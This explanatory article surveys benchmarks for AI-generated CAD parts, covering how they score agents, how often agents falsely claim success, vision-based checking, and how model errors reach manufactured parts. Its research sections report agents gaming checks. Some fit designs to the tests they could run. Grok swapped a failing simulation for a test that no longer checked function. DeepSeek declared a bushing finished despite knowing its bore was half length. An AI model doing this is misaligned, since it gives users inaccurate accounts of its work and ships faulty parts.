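Parametric CAD Bench comes from Chen and colleagues at the company gNucleus AI. Version 3 has 100 tasks in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. In 30 tasks, the agent receives a written description with dimensions. In another 30, it builds a part from a description and then a modified version. In the remaining 40, it receives only an engineering drawing. The agent must produce a FreeCAD file with an editable history of modelling steps, so a correct shape without that history scores zero.

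A program gives each part two scores between 0 and 1. The geometry score, g, compares the volume, surface area, distribution of mass and positions of the faces with a reference. The specification score, s, depends on the dimensions that the task names:

s = 1 − f / min(n, 10), but never below 0

Here n is the number of named dimensions and f is the number that are wrong or that the program can't find in the file. The reward for a part is 2gs / (g + s), which is zero if either score is zero. In tasks with a modified version, the program combines the two files' rewards with the same formula.

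Two of the tasks show how much the two scores can differ. One is a plate 549 mm tall with 18 openings between diagonal struts and 86 named dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code got 74 of the dimensions right but received a reward of zero, because ten failures are enough to bring s to zero. Nine of the 13 systems also got zero, including this one. The other task is a forked connector with 44 named dimensions. Two systems got every dimension right, but their rewards were only 0.419 because their geometry scores were 0.265. A part can match all its named dimensions and still have the wrong shape in places they don't cover.

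The usual tolerance is 1% of the dimension, which is strict for a bolt hole but loose for parts that must fit together closely. It allows the 40 mm hole for a 6203 bearing to be off by 0.4 mm, far more than the difference between a tight fit and a sliding one.

In the results of 24 September 2026, the best system was Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, which had a mean reward of 61.03% over all the tasks and 84.66% on the drawings. The reward gives partial credit, so its mean is not the percentage of parts that were right. A part with a perfect geometry score and three wrong dimensions out of 20 gets 0.82, so a set of such parts would have a mean reward of 82% even though none of them met its specification.

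Only six of the 40 drawing tasks received a reward of exactly 1 from any of the 13 systems, so no system can have made more than six perfect parts (15%). But a perfect reward is too strict a measure of usefulness. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 86 dimensions of the large plate right and received 0.999, and Chen and colleagues point out that an identical shape built by a different route can lose marks because its faces are divided differently. The share of usable parts may therefore be well above 15%, but nobody can calculate it from the mean. A user would need the claim precision, which is the share of parts declared finished that meet every tested requirement.

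Scores of zero are easier to interpret. Across all systems and tasks, 393 of 1,300 attempts (30%) scored zero, and the share was 42% in the tasks with a modified version. Only 34 of the 393 involved an interrupted run, a missing file or a crash of the scoring program. In the other 359, the program checked the agent's output and rejected it. A zero doesn't always mean the shape was wrong, because the program also rejects files without the required modelling history.

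*CAD-from-Code* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, checks local details more directly. The researchers generate each part from a program and derive the drawing from the same data, so they know the correct answer exactly. They also generate test volumes that mark where a part must have material and where it must be empty. For the plate, the volumes at the four hole positions would have to be empty. The plate with the stray hole would fail this test, however high its IoU, because it has metal in one of those volumes.

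The benchmark by Li and colleagues has 44 parts to rebuild from drawings, 13 assemblies and 28 tasks about recovering missing annotations on drawings. The annotation tasks, a third of the total, use only 11 designs and test whether a model can read a drawing rather than build a part. Six agents scored between 0.293 and 0.727 overall. Four CAD experts reviewed all the tasks, and Li and colleagues report that agents performed similarly on generated parts and on parts that experts had designed.

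### Scores for function

*CAD-bench*, a different benchmark from BenchCAD, tests whether parts work. Its 17 tasks range from a cube to a right-angle gearbox. For threads, the grader measures features such as pitch and handedness. For gearboxes, it simulates the parts in the graphics program Blender to check whether they transmit the required motion.

The developers tested this grader on deliberate mistakes and compared its verdict with a general geometry score:

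| Deliberate mistake | Valid file? | General geometry score | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flange with its bolt circle 1 mm too small | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flange without its four bolt holes | Yes | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Threaded M3 screw without a socket in its head | Yes | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Solid bar in place of a pair of gears | Yes | – | 0 |

The solid bar correctly scores zero. But the socket-head screw scores 0.63 even though it has no socket and can't be tightened, and the flange scores 0.80 even though it may not fit over its bolts. So a high average on this benchmark doesn't guarantee working parts either, although the grader is much stricter than one that only checks whether the file is valid.

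Models without tools, which wrote their code in one go, averaged 0.93 on the three easiest tasks and 0.04 on the four functional ones. Agents, which could run their code and revise it, averaged 0.91 and 0.14 on the same two groups. On an L-bracket, agents averaged 0.91 and models without tools 0.63. The best overall scores were 59.9% for a model without tools (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 67.7% for an agent (GPT-5.4 mini in OpenAI's Codex). A current agent would probably score well above these results on the functional tasks, because the runs date from April 2026 and OpenAI and Google have released much stronger models since.

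The simulation treats every part as perfectly rigid, so a gearbox whose teeth would snap under load can pass. Newer benchmarks also test strength. *CADEngBench* (2026) compares a part's simulated response to a load with that of a reference, and tests whether the part changes predictably when a user alters a dimension. Current models struggled with edits that affect function and with precise assembly.

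*CADAgentBench* (Wu, 3 December 2026) tests 11 agents on 200 tasks drawn from industrial parts and published standards. Wu changed some of the dimensions so that a model couldn't simply recall them, as it might for a standard part like the 6203 bearing. The best agent scored 75.0%. Agents could run a structural simulation while designing, but a separate program then tested their parts under loads the agents had not seen. The agents tended to fit their parts to the checks they could run and then fail the final test.

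Circuit boards have more ready-made checks than mechanical parts. An electrical rule check finds faults such as two outputs wired together, and a design rule check finds copper tracks that are too close to each other. A board can pass both and still have a resistor of the wrong value, so EEBench, a benchmark for AI-designed circuits, adds simulation and a constraint solver. It does most of this through atopile, a tool for describing circuits as code, so a model's score may depend partly on how well it can use atopile. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that a good electrical design is hard to define in a form a program can check, since most engineers judge by intuition and experience.

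### One part, several scores

The plate with the stray hole has an IoU of 0.988. The formula from Chen and colleagues gives it at most 0.89 if the task specifies 12 dimensions, including two coordinates for each hole. The plate's volume and surface area are exactly right, so only the distribution of mass and the positions of the faces can lower its geometry score. The plate fails under the rule that Mallis and colleagues use, which requires a design to pass every test. Because the same plate can score so differently, a difference of ten or twenty points between two benchmarks is weak evidence of which system is better.

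| Benchmark | Run by | What the score covers | Best score | Results from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD 2.1 | University researchers | Resemblance to a reference design | 0.835 | November 2026 |
| Parametric CAD Bench v3 | gNucleus AI | Geometry and named dimensions | 61.0% | September 2026 |
| *CAD-bench* | Anonymous researchers | Dimensions, threads and simulated motion | 67.7% | April 2026 |
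| *CAD-from-Code* | Alibaba and two universities | Dimensions, local features, annotations and assembly | 0.727 | November 2026 |
| *CADAgentBench* | Wu | True-size geometry and unseen loads | 75.0% | December 2026 |

The tasks differ as much as the formulas. A drawing gives nearly every dimension, while a short description leaves the model to choose some. The BenchCAD 2.1 figure also averages circuit boards with mechanical parts. Weighting changes scores even within one benchmark. *CAD-bench* gives its four functional tasks the most weight, which puts the best agent at 67.7%. If all four difficulty levels counted equally, the same run would score 78.1%. According to Stevenson, the BenchCAD team warns against comparing scores from different harnesses, or from versions 2.0 and 2.1.

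Chance also affects the results. Each system in Parametric CAD Bench had one scored attempt per task. The leading systems fell between 57% and 61%, and Chen and colleagues don't treat their order as settled.

Comparisons over time are more reliable when the test and the harness stay the same. On BenchCAD 2.1 in Claude Code, one new release of Claude Fable raised the score from 0.444 to 0.835. On Parametric CAD Bench, also in Claude Code, moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 raised the overall score from 50.9% to 61.0%, a gain of 10.1 points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 15). Nearly all of this gain came from the drawing tasks, where the mean reward rose from 62.6% to 84.7%. On parts built from a written description, it rose from 49.5% to 50.9%. No system has yet earned a reward above zero on five of the tasks that require both a part and a modified version of it.

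## Can the tool tell when its own design is wrong?

A model that writes a CAD program in one go gets no information about the finished part, so if it says the part meets the specification, it is relying on the same reasoning that produced the code. An agent that can run its program and read measurements has better evidence. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues and colleagues tested how much difference this evidence makes. For every attempt, they recorded whether the agent claimed to have finished and whether the part was right.

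### Thirteen parts and three ways of working

All 13 tasks concern single parts. Five parts have one main feature, such as a washer or a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Six combine several features, such as a stepped shaft, a flanged bushing or an L-bracket. In the other two tasks, the agent edits existing code, for instance to enlarge a bore while keeping the part's volume under a limit. The grader's 122 checks cover every written requirement.

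The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Each model attempted each of the 13 tasks three times in each of three conditions, for a total of 156 attempts per condition.

In the single-pass condition, the model received the specification and replied once with build123d code. It was instructed to add the word DONE and a confidence between 0 and 1 if it was confident that the part met the specification.

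In the measured condition, the harness ran the code and returned the kernel's measurements of overall size, volume, centre of mass, number of separate solids, and the radius, axis, position and length of every cylindrical feature. The feedback contained no target values or verdict, so the model still had to compare the numbers with the specification. If the model sent DONE together with new code, the harness did not accept it until the model had received measurements of that code. Each attempt allowed four turns, plus one more in which the model could confirm its last version.

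In the checker condition, the same model filled three roles. A planner wrote the steps, a coder wrote the program, and a checker compared the specification with the kernel's measurements, then passed the part or sent it back for revision. The coder and checker had at most three rounds.

### What the agents claimed

The silent failure rate is the share of all attempts in which the agent declares a valid but wrong part finished, so an agent that never declares a part finished gets the best possible score, zero. Claim precision is calculated only over the attempts declared finished.

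| Out of 156 attempts | Single pass | Measured | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared finished | 153 | 126 | 89 |
| Passed every check | 100 | 121 | 96 |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| Correct but not declared finished | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Claim precision | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

The claim precision of 64% overstates the danger of the single pass, because 33 of the 55 wrong claims came with code that never produced a valid solid, which a user would notice at once. Among the 120 claimed parts that were valid solids, 98 (82%) were correct. In the measured condition every claimed part was a valid solid, so the comparable figure is 96%.

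Models used the measurements to repair parts, which raised the number of correct ones from 100 to 121. They also mostly stopped claiming success for parts they couldn't repair. Judging by the published counts, at least 21 measured attempts ended with a valid but wrong part that the model didn't declare finished, and five ended with one that it did. The models declared every correct part finished, so with measurements they could usually tell a correct part from a wrong one. Each measured attempt used about 13 times as much input text and twice as much output as an attempt without measurements.

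The checker pipeline reached nearly the same claim precision but finished far fewer parts. Fifty-three of its attempts never produced a valid solid, which Rodrigues and colleagues attribute to the coder receiving the checker's comments instead of the kernel's raw output. The checker also judged the final valid parts poorly. It rejected 14, 11 of which were correct, and passed four of the seven that were wrong. These counts don't include any useful corrections it may have prompted in earlier rounds.

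The planner, coder and checker also each produced their own list of the part's intended or actual dimensions. Disagreement among the lists would not have warned a user that a part was wrong. On a scale from 0 (full agreement) to 1, it averaged 0.107 for valid but wrong parts and 0.105 for correct ones.

The measured condition's advantage over the single pass is well supported for these tasks. When the researchers paired attempts by task, model and repetition, 18 silent failures disappeared in the measured condition and one new one appeared. The rates themselves are much less certain. The 95% interval around 14.1% runs from 5.8% to 24.4%, because the rate depends heavily on which 13 tasks are in the set.

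### What a stated confidence is worth

In the single pass, the models' stated confidence averaged 0.97, but only 64% of the parts were correct. A well-calibrated model would be right about 97% of the time at that confidence. To measure calibration, Rodrigues and colleagues sorted attempts by stated confidence into five groups of equal size, calculated the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct parts in each group, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 0.32 for the single pass, 0.09 for the measured condition and 0.11 for the checker.

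A model can have a small calibration gap and still not help anyone find the bad parts. If it is right 78% of the time and gives every part a confidence of 0.78, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which parts to inspect. The researchers therefore computed the probability that a correct part receives a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. With measurements, this rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek V3.2. For Qwen3.7-Max it fell from 0.65 to 0.50, because the model stated 1.0 whatever the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures to rank. A rule such as "inspect everything below 0.9" would work well with Haiku but would flag nothing from Qwen.

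### Does the duty to measure matter?

The measured condition adds feedback and a rule to the single pass. Under the rule, a model cannot declare a part finished in the same message as code that has not been measured yet. To separate the effects of the feedback and the rule, Rodrigues and colleagues ran another 156 attempts with the same feedback but without the rule.

Having measurements available helped little when a model could finish without waiting for them. There were 14 silent failures, compared with 5 under the rule and 22 in the single pass. Claim precision was 67.6% and the success rate was 64.1%, both close to the single-pass results.

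The evidence that the rule reduces silent failures is only suggestive. There were 14 silent failures without the rule and 5 with it, but a gap at least that large would turn up in about one experiment in 18 even if the rule had no effect (p = 0.056). The test also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the attempts as independent although they come from only 13 tasks. With the rule, silent failures fell from 6 to 1 for Haiku, from 4 to 0 for Sonnet and from 4 to 2 for DeepSeek, but rose from 0 to 2 for Qwen. The Sonnet and Qwen runs without the rule also took place three months after the runs with it, and Sonnet's later runs went through a different service.

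The difference in claim precision is far too large to be chance. Some of it probably comes from programs that crashed, as in the single pass, and those failures would have been obvious to anyone. So the rule clearly stops premature claims, and it probably also prevents some silent failures. Since it takes a developer almost no effort to add, that seems like enough reason to adopt it.

### A bushing with half a bore

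A flanged bushing is a sleeve with a collar at one end, and a shaft normally runs through it. One task required a bushing with a 20 mm bore along its full 30 mm length. In a measured attempt, DeepSeek V3.2's bore stopped at 15 mm. Centring a 30 mm cutting cylinder on the end face could have caused this, because half of the cylinder would lie outside the part. If so, it is the same kind of mistake as in the plate whose holes left a 3 mm floor.

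The kernel's measurements included the bore's 15 mm length. In its final reply, the model noted that this was half the required length, but still ended with DONE at a confidence of 0.60. The harness accepted the claim because its rule only requires a model to receive the measurements, without requiring it to act on them. An ordinary program would have rejected the part if somebody had written a check comparing 15 with 30. The confidence was somewhat informative here, since no other silent failure had a lower one and the average for silent failures was 0.93.

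### The bracket with two depths

Thirteen of the 31 silent failures across the three conditions were L-brackets, including three of the five in the measured condition and all four in the checker condition. For the L-bracket, the grader expected an overall depth of 40 mm, but the team's engineer read the task text as 48 mm. The engineer accepted nine of the 13 brackets.

Measuring the part cannot settle this kind of disagreement. A model that follows the engineer's reading of the text builds a bracket 48 mm deep, receives a measurement of 48 mm, and accepts the part as correct. To avoid the failure, it would have to detect that the text has two readings and prompt the user to choose one, as in the system by Yuan and colleagues. Most of these failures are arguably faults in the specification, though four of the 13 brackets were also wrong under the engineer's reading.

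Without the ambiguous L-bracket task, there were 16 silent failures in 144 single-pass attempts (11.1%), two in the measured condition (1.4%) and none with the checker. So that task raises the rates but doesn't cause the difference between conditions.

### Who checks the grader?

The grader also missed some faults. In a single pass, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a plate with four holes that went 5 mm into 8 mm of material, and the first version of the grader passed it. After a critical review of their tests, Rodrigues and colleagues added checks on the length of each cylinder, the position of every bolt hole, the centre of mass and the number of solids. When they regraded 519 stored attempts, 18 changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. Seventeen of those 18 were silent failures. The collection contained 48 silent failures in total, so the first grader had missed about a third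 of them.

The engineer's blind review of 81 parts tested the improved version. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance, was 0.64, below the team's target of at least 0.8. Without the L-bracket, kappa was 0.87. Among the remaining 62 parts, the engineer accepted four that the grader had failed, three of which had counted as silent failures. If the engineer was right about those three, the single-pass figure for silent failures drops from 22 to 20 and the measured figure from 5 to 4.

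The review is weaker evidence about how often the grader passes bad parts. It covered only 25 randomly chosen parts that the grader had passed, and the engineer failed one of them, an L-bracket. Finding nothing wrong with the other 24 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 12%. The engineer was one of the paper's authors, and nobody else repeated the judgements.

Halving all the tolerances changed no verdict, so the silent failures were mostly gross errors, such as a missing counterbore (the wider recess that takes a bolt head). But at a quarter of the original tolerances, silent failures rose to 33 in the single pass, 17 in the measured condition and 14 with the checker. An agent with measurements is evidently better at noticing a missing feature than a small deviation, but a small deviation is enough to ruin a bearing seat.

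### Newer models

The experiment dates mostly from June 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. More capable models did better even within the experiment. Among valid parts declared finished in a single pass, 37% were wrong for DeepSeek V3.2 and 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8% for Qwen3.7-Max. Rodrigues and colleagues had predicted that silent failures would improve much more slowly than a model's ability to produce working code, but they report that the data don't support this. With measurements, Sonnet got all 39 of its attempts right, so a current model is unlikely to fail many of these tasks. The tasks also use standard parts that are common in training data. The 14.1% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the error rate of today's tools, or of any tool on unfamiliar parts.

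Agents have a different weakness on harder designs, where they may have to decide what to test. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents design 46 kinds of mechanism. With a simulator and tests they chose themselves, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of them and xAI's Grok 4.6 completed 10. When the harness supplied a test for every required function and explained each failure, GPT-6 Astra completed 22 and Grok 4.6 completed 19.

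Astra tested the timekeeping and the striker of a mechanical alarm clock separately, but never the full sequence of setting, triggering and stopping the alarm. In the design it delivered, the hour wheel collided with the alarm lever. When Grok's simulation of a ratchet screwdriver under load produced invalid numbers, it switched to a much shorter test, which ran without errors but no longer checked whether the tool could drive a screw. Astra did state that the full alarm sequence was unverified, and Grok did describe its result as a smoke test, a quick check that something runs at all. These disclosures are much better than reporting a design as done with 0.97 confidence, but they only help users who read the notes.

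### Checking by looking

Measurements cover only the properties someone thought to measure, while a picture shows the whole part. Many tools therefore render the part and use a *vision-language model*, which accepts images as well as text, to check whether the part looks right.

*Generating CAD Code with Vision-Language Models for 3D Designs* (Alrashedy, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, CADCodeVerify. The model turns the user's description into two to five yes-or-no questions, then answers each with "yes", "no" or "unclear" from four pictures of the part taken at 90-degree intervals. Every answer other than "yes" goes into a request to correct the code. If all the answers are "yes", the process stops.

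On 200 objects, two rounds of CADCodeVerify reduced the typical distance between GPT-4's surfaces and the correct ones from 0.155 to 0.127, where 1 is the side of a cube that just contains the part. Telling the model the exact differences in size, volume and number of faces between its part and the correct one reduced the distance to 0.103, but in real use nobody has a correct part to compare with. On a subset of 50 objects, the distance was 0.120 with written feedback from a person and 0.137 with CADCodeVerify.

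The gains were probably small because the answers were often wrong. Alrashedy and colleagues checked the answers for 50 objects by hand and found 64.6% correct in the first round and 68.2% in the second. A mistaken "yes" is particularly harmful because it removes that question from the feedback.

Current tools still use the same idea. *ArtisanCAD* (2026) sends eight views of the design to a vision-language model and revises the design until the model approves it or the budget runs out. The agent in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) can also inspect its part from many angles.

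Small errors are hard to see in any picture. If an 80 mm plate spans 800 pixels, each pixel covers 0.1 mm. A 5 mm hole is then only five pixels narrower than a 5.5 mm hole, and an error of 0.02 mm in a bearing seat is a fifth of a pixel, too small to see. Some errors, such as a hole that should go all the way through but doesn't, are visible only from certain directions.

Models also struggle with much larger differences. *Blueprint2CAD* (Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six vision-language models could tell if a front-view drawing and a shaded render depicted the same part. Half of the 1,000 pairs matched, and in the other half the render showed a different part. The models were right 52% to 67% of the time, and each had its own bias. When the drawings included dimensions, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 85% of the matching pairs but also 67% of the mismatched ones. Gemini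 3.6 Flash rejected 93% of the mismatched pairs but also 59% of the matching ones. In a design loop, a model with Claude's bias would approve most wrong parts, and one with Gemini's would reject most correct ones.

Asking the models to reason step by step changed their biases but did not make any model significantly more accurate. The test is hard because a front view and a top view of a part share only its width, so some pairs may be impossible to decide. Valverde and colleagues also used smaller models rather than the developers' best.

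GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model, did somewhat better on a broader test in *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content* (Li, Lin and Ye, 2026). Models were given several views of a 3D object and a claim about it, then asked whether the claim was true and why. On the examples that people also judged, people scored 87.8% and Astra 66.2%. Astra was good at judging relations between an object's parts, scoring 90.3% on the full set. But it scored 50.0%, exactly chance, on a task that asked whether a CAD model matched a photograph, where the researchers had made the negative cases by slightly deforming the surface. People scored 80% on that task. Across all the models, 36.5% of correct rejections came with a reason that missed the actual fault, which in a repair loop would lead the next correction to change the wrong thing.

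Much of that benchmark has little to do with machine parts, since it includes human faces and moving animals. An unreliable judge can also still be useful for choosing among many candidates. Li and colleagues generated 16 objects from each of 40 pictures and listed seven requirements for each picture. A random choice met all seven requirements 27% of the time, compared with 55% for Astra's choice and 90% for the best choice by human judgement.

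Experiments have given mixed results on whether pictures improve the finished design. Mallis and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 four views of each attempt in addition to error messages. The share of parts that passed every test rose from 48.0% to 48.5% with detailed prompts and stayed at 69.5% with short ones. Zhang and colleagues took all images away from the agents that designed the mechanisms. Astra then completed 20 of the 46 instead of 22, and Grok 18 instead of 19. With one attempt per mechanism, differences of this size could easily be chance. The agents had rarely looked at renders even when they could.

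In *TraceCAD* (2026), however, removing the rendered images produced the weakest geometry of all the variants tested, and in *CADSmith* it clearly worsened results only on the most complex parts. Both scored resemblance to a reference shape, as Alrashedy and colleagues had done, whereas Mallis and Zhang and their colleagues tested requirements and function. The results probably differ because pictures help a model detect a missing arm or a badly placed block, but not a hole of the wrong diameter, and correcting the larger errors improves resemblance a lot. The experiments also used different models, so this explanation remains a guess.

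Pictures are also a weak basis for the final judgment of a design. Mallis and colleagues had five experts judge 125 generated parts and compared the majority opinion with several automatic scores. A part the experts accepted scored higher than one they rejected with probability 0.68 when the score came from a vision-language model, and 0.85 when it was based on executable tests.

*Separating perception from reasoning in vision-language models* (2026) compared how well three leading models classified 210 crystal structures from images and from the exact geometry as text. The models misclassified between 53 and 65 structures from images, and between 17 and 44 from text. With text, each model corrected at least 44 of its earlier errors but misclassified at least 10 structures it had classified correctly from images.

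## How does an error in the model reach the manufactured part?

A wrong number in a CAD program does no harm until somebody makes the part. The error can be found during export, slicing, manufacture, inspection or assembly, but most of these stages check the part against the CAD model rather than the original request, so a mistake in the CAD model often goes undetected.

### Export

Exporting a model to an STL file can't correct a wrong diameter, and it adds another error if it replaces a round hole with a coarse polygon. If the polygon's corners lie on a 5.5 mm circle, its flat sides make the hole slightly narrower. With 32 sides the narrowest width is 5.47 mm, which hardly matters, but with eight it is 5.08 mm, and an M5 bolt barely passes.

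Export can also leave gaps between triangles. The Library of Congress's *STL (STereoLithography) File Format Family* cites a 2003 analysis in which this happened frequently, though it adds that better software has since eased some of the format's problems. A valid solid from CadQuery normally exports as a closed mesh, so gaps are more of a worry with tools that generate meshes directly.

STL files don't record a unit of length, which is a problem for both. RustySocket (2020), in *Fusion360 STL file being imported with wrong units into Prusaslicer*, asked Prusa's user forum why a design drawn at 5.5 inches had arrived in the slicer at 5.5 mm. An inch is 25.4 mm, so this error makes a part 25.4 times too small in each direction and about 16,400 times too small in volume. The L-bracket would be 2.4 mm wide. The opposite mistake would make it more than a metre and a half wide, too big for any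 desktop printer.

Some programs try to infer the unit. 3D Systems' *Part Units* describes software that compares the part's size with the printer's platform and displays a warning if it can't determine the unit. Printago's *--convert-unit* documents an optional command in two popular slicers that uses only the part's volume. If a part has less than 8 mm³ of material, the command assumes the file is in inches and enlarges the part 25.4 times. (Below 0.008 mm³, it assumes metres.) This would restore the shrunken L-bracket, at 2.4 mm³, to its proper size, but it would miss a solid block of 100 × 60 × 25 mm, which has a volume of 9.2 mm³ even after shrinking. The command would also enlarge a genuine washer for an M2 screw, 5 mm across and 0.3 mm thick, to 127 mm across, because its volume is under 5 mm³.

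A part the size of a grain of rice is easy to notice, but fixing it by hand can be riskier. In *Proper scaling for the Prusa Slicer* (2026), another thread on Prusa's forum, one user says the slicer usually recognises inch files but occasionally doesn't. Someone replies that an inch is 24.5 mm, warning that the advice may be off. The correct figure is 25.4 mm, so anyone who scaled the L-bracket by 24.5 would get a base 57.9 mm wide instead of 60 mm, which would look normal on screen.

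Newer formats such as STEP and 3MF remove the ambiguity by recording the unit in the file. 3MF, a printing format, became an international standard in 2025, and the 3MF Consortium advertises that the format also requires closed geometry. But recording the unit doesn't correct a number that was wrong before export. If a language model copies a width of 2 inches into its program as a plain 2, and the exporter labels all lengths as millimetres, the file will unambiguously describe a part 2 mm wide. A check on overall size would catch this error.

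### Slicing, and repairs nobody asked for

A slicer cuts the mesh with horizontal planes, one per layer. Each cut gives a set of outlines, and the slicer fills the area inside them with lines of plastic. The plate whose holes stop 3 mm short is 8 mm thick, so at a layer height of 0.2 mm it needs 40 layers. If it prints with the holes facing up, the first 15 layers are solid and the other 25 have two round openings. The slicer doesn't flag this as an error, since many parts have blind holes. Someone checking the preview layer by layer could spot the mistake.

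A gap in the mesh leaves an outline open, and an open outline has no inside to fill. The slicer must either fail or close the outline using only the surrounding triangles. Prusa's *Corrupted 3D models for printing* says that modern slicers are good at repairing models "without you even noticing". PrusaSlicer puts a warning symbol beside some damaged models, but the user doesn't have to approve the repair first.

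Silent repair is convenient when the missing surface is obvious, such as a pinhole in a flat wall. For larger gaps there may be no right answer in the file. Ultimaker's *Mesh fixes settings*, the help page for the slicer Cura, concedes about one type of damage that "It's impossible to know how the missing geometry should look". The page describes several optional repairs, and whether they help depends on what the designer meant:

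- "Union overlapping volumes" slices two interpenetrating shapes as one. This is what the L-bracket needs if a program has placed two boxes in one mesh without fusing them. But UNC Charlotte's *Mesh Fixes* warns that it can also make internal cavities disappear.
- "Remove all holes" keeps only the outer outline of each layer. It fills an unwanted hollow inside a cube, and on a plate that lies flat it would fill the bolt holes too.

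An STL file also stores a *normal* for each triangle, an arrow at right angles to it that should point out of the part. If the normal points inwards, a slicer may treat the inside as the outside and fill a region that should be empty.

*Formalizing Linear Motion G-Code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (He, Nandi and Pai, 2025) compares two slicers, Cura and PrusaSlicer, on 52 models that had caused trouble, nearly all taken from bug reports and user forums. With the same settings, the two programs gave similar results for only 12 models. Cura was closer to the original model on 16 and PrusaSlicer on 20. On two others, both went wrong in different places, and PrusaSlicer produced no output for the remaining two.

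They also tried two dedicated repair tools on 37 of the models for which nobody had suggested a fix. MeshLab fully repaired two and introduced new slicing defects in four. Meshmixer fully repaired three and introduced new defects in 11, and in three more it improved one aspect of the model while damaging another. These models were unusually hard to repair, so the figures are a poor guide to repairing an ordinary bracket, but they show that repair can introduce new faults.

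The difficulty is old. Attene (2016), in *As-exact-as-possible repair of unprintable STL files*, ran a figurine with a paper-thin cloak through two existing tools. One patched the cloak coarsely, and the other, Meshmixer, slightly distorted the whole figure. *From 3D Models to 3D Prints* (2017) attributes Meshmixer's distortion to its method of rebuilding the entire surface. Few people would care about this on a figurine, but on a bearing seat, an even distortion of a few hundredths of a millimetre could be worse than a visible hole, because the part still looks sound.

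Slicing can remove details even from a perfect mesh. In 12 of the models that He and colleagues studied, the slicer left out or altered features too small for the printer's nozzle. Mesh repair tools don't usually check for this, since whether a feature is too small depends on the nozzle and the settings. If a language model gives an enclosure a rib 0.3 mm thick, the rib may pass every measurement in the CAD model and still be missing from the print.

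GlitchFinder detects such losses by slicing the model twice, once as it stands and once rotated by 90 degrees, and comparing the results. It located the losses in all 50 problem models its developers tested. But it can't detect a hole modeled with the wrong diameter, because the diameter is the same in both orientations.

For a milled part, the software usually works from the exact faces of a STEP file, which avoids the repair problem. Any wrong dimensions still carry over to the toolpath. If a hole is mistakenly modeled as 5 mm deep, the toolpath sends the drill 5 mm down.

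### Printing or cutting the part

By this point the design is a long list of movements. He et al. compare reading G-code to debugging assembly language, because it consists of coordinates with little trace of the features they came from. An operator can't tell from a line that moves the nozzle to X151.801 Y158.165 that a bolt hole is in the wrong place.

The machine adds its own deviations to those in the model. Attene describes one caused by the width of the plastic line. If the centre of a 0.4 mm line follows the wall of a 5.5 mm hole exactly, half the line's width lands inside the hole and leaves a 5.1 mm opening. Good slicers shift the path to compensate. A hole already slightly too small in the model has less room for any deviation that remains.

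The material is also determined at this stage, when someone loads a spool or clamps a block. Neither the L-bracket's program nor its STL file records that it should be aluminium. A plastic bracket can have exactly the right hole diameters, thickness and volume, but it will bend at least twenty times as far as an aluminium one under the same load. Geometric checks don't detect this error because they don't test the material.

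An accident in England that did not involve AI shows that a part made from the wrong material can end up in a flying aircraft. On 18 March 2025 a Cozy Mk IV, a light aircraft built from a kit, lost all engine power at about 500 feet while approaching Gloucestershire Airport. It landed short of the runway and hit an antenna installation. The pilot had minor injuries and the aircraft was destroyed. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) found that a 3D-printed plastic elbow, which carried air to the engine, had softened in the heat and collapsed.

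Two samples from the printed elbow softened at 52.8 and 54.0 °C. The owner who installed it had bought it at an airshow, and understood from the seller that the plastic was a carbon-fibre ABS that softens at 105 °C. The aircraft's plans showed an elbow of glass fibre and epoxy that softens at 84 °C, so on the figures he had, the printed one seemed better.

The modified fuel system had passed flight tests and won approval from the Light Aircraft Association in 2022, and it had run for 37 hours by the time of the accident. The association never assessed the elbow, because the owner's parts list omitted it. The elbow's material differed from the plans, and it also lacked the short aluminium tube that the plans specified to support its end. Someone could have found the missing tube by comparing the elbow with the plans, but not by measuring it against the file used to print it, however precise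 the measurements.

### Inspection against the wrong reference

Inspectors traditionally measured parts against a drawing with dimensions and tolerances. Under *model-based definition*, the CAD model, with tolerances attached to its faces, is the official specification, and inspection software can read the intended values directly from it. This avoids relying on a separate drawing, which can contradict the model or go out of date.

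It also means that an error in the model becomes part of the standard. For the L-bracket with 11 mm holes, the inspector's software reads a nominal diameter of 11 mm, the probe measures 11.02 mm, and the part passes. The plate with the 3 mm floor also passes, because its holes are 5 mm deep in both the model and the metal. In both cases, the inspector has correctly confirmed that the workshop made what the model defines. A conventional drawing generated from the same model would contain the same error. A drawing helps only if its dimensions come from elsewhere, such as the datasheet of the component that the part has to hold.

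Better process control can make a part match an incorrect model more closely. Stratasys' *GrabCAD Print Release Notes* describe a feature for improving the accuracy of 3D prints. The user measures a printed part and matches each measurement to a feature in the CAD model, and the software then produces an adjusted model whose next print should be closer to the nominal size. If the holes in a bracket are modeled at 11 mm when they should be 5.5 mm, this adjustment should bring the printed holes closer to 11 mm.

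Researchers have had the same trouble with their test data. Rodrigues and colleagues report that *CADSmith*'s developers wrote their own test prompts because the reference shapes in earlier machine-generated datasets no longer matched their prompts. A tool that correctly followed one of these mismatched prompts would lose marks.

### Two plates and two bolts

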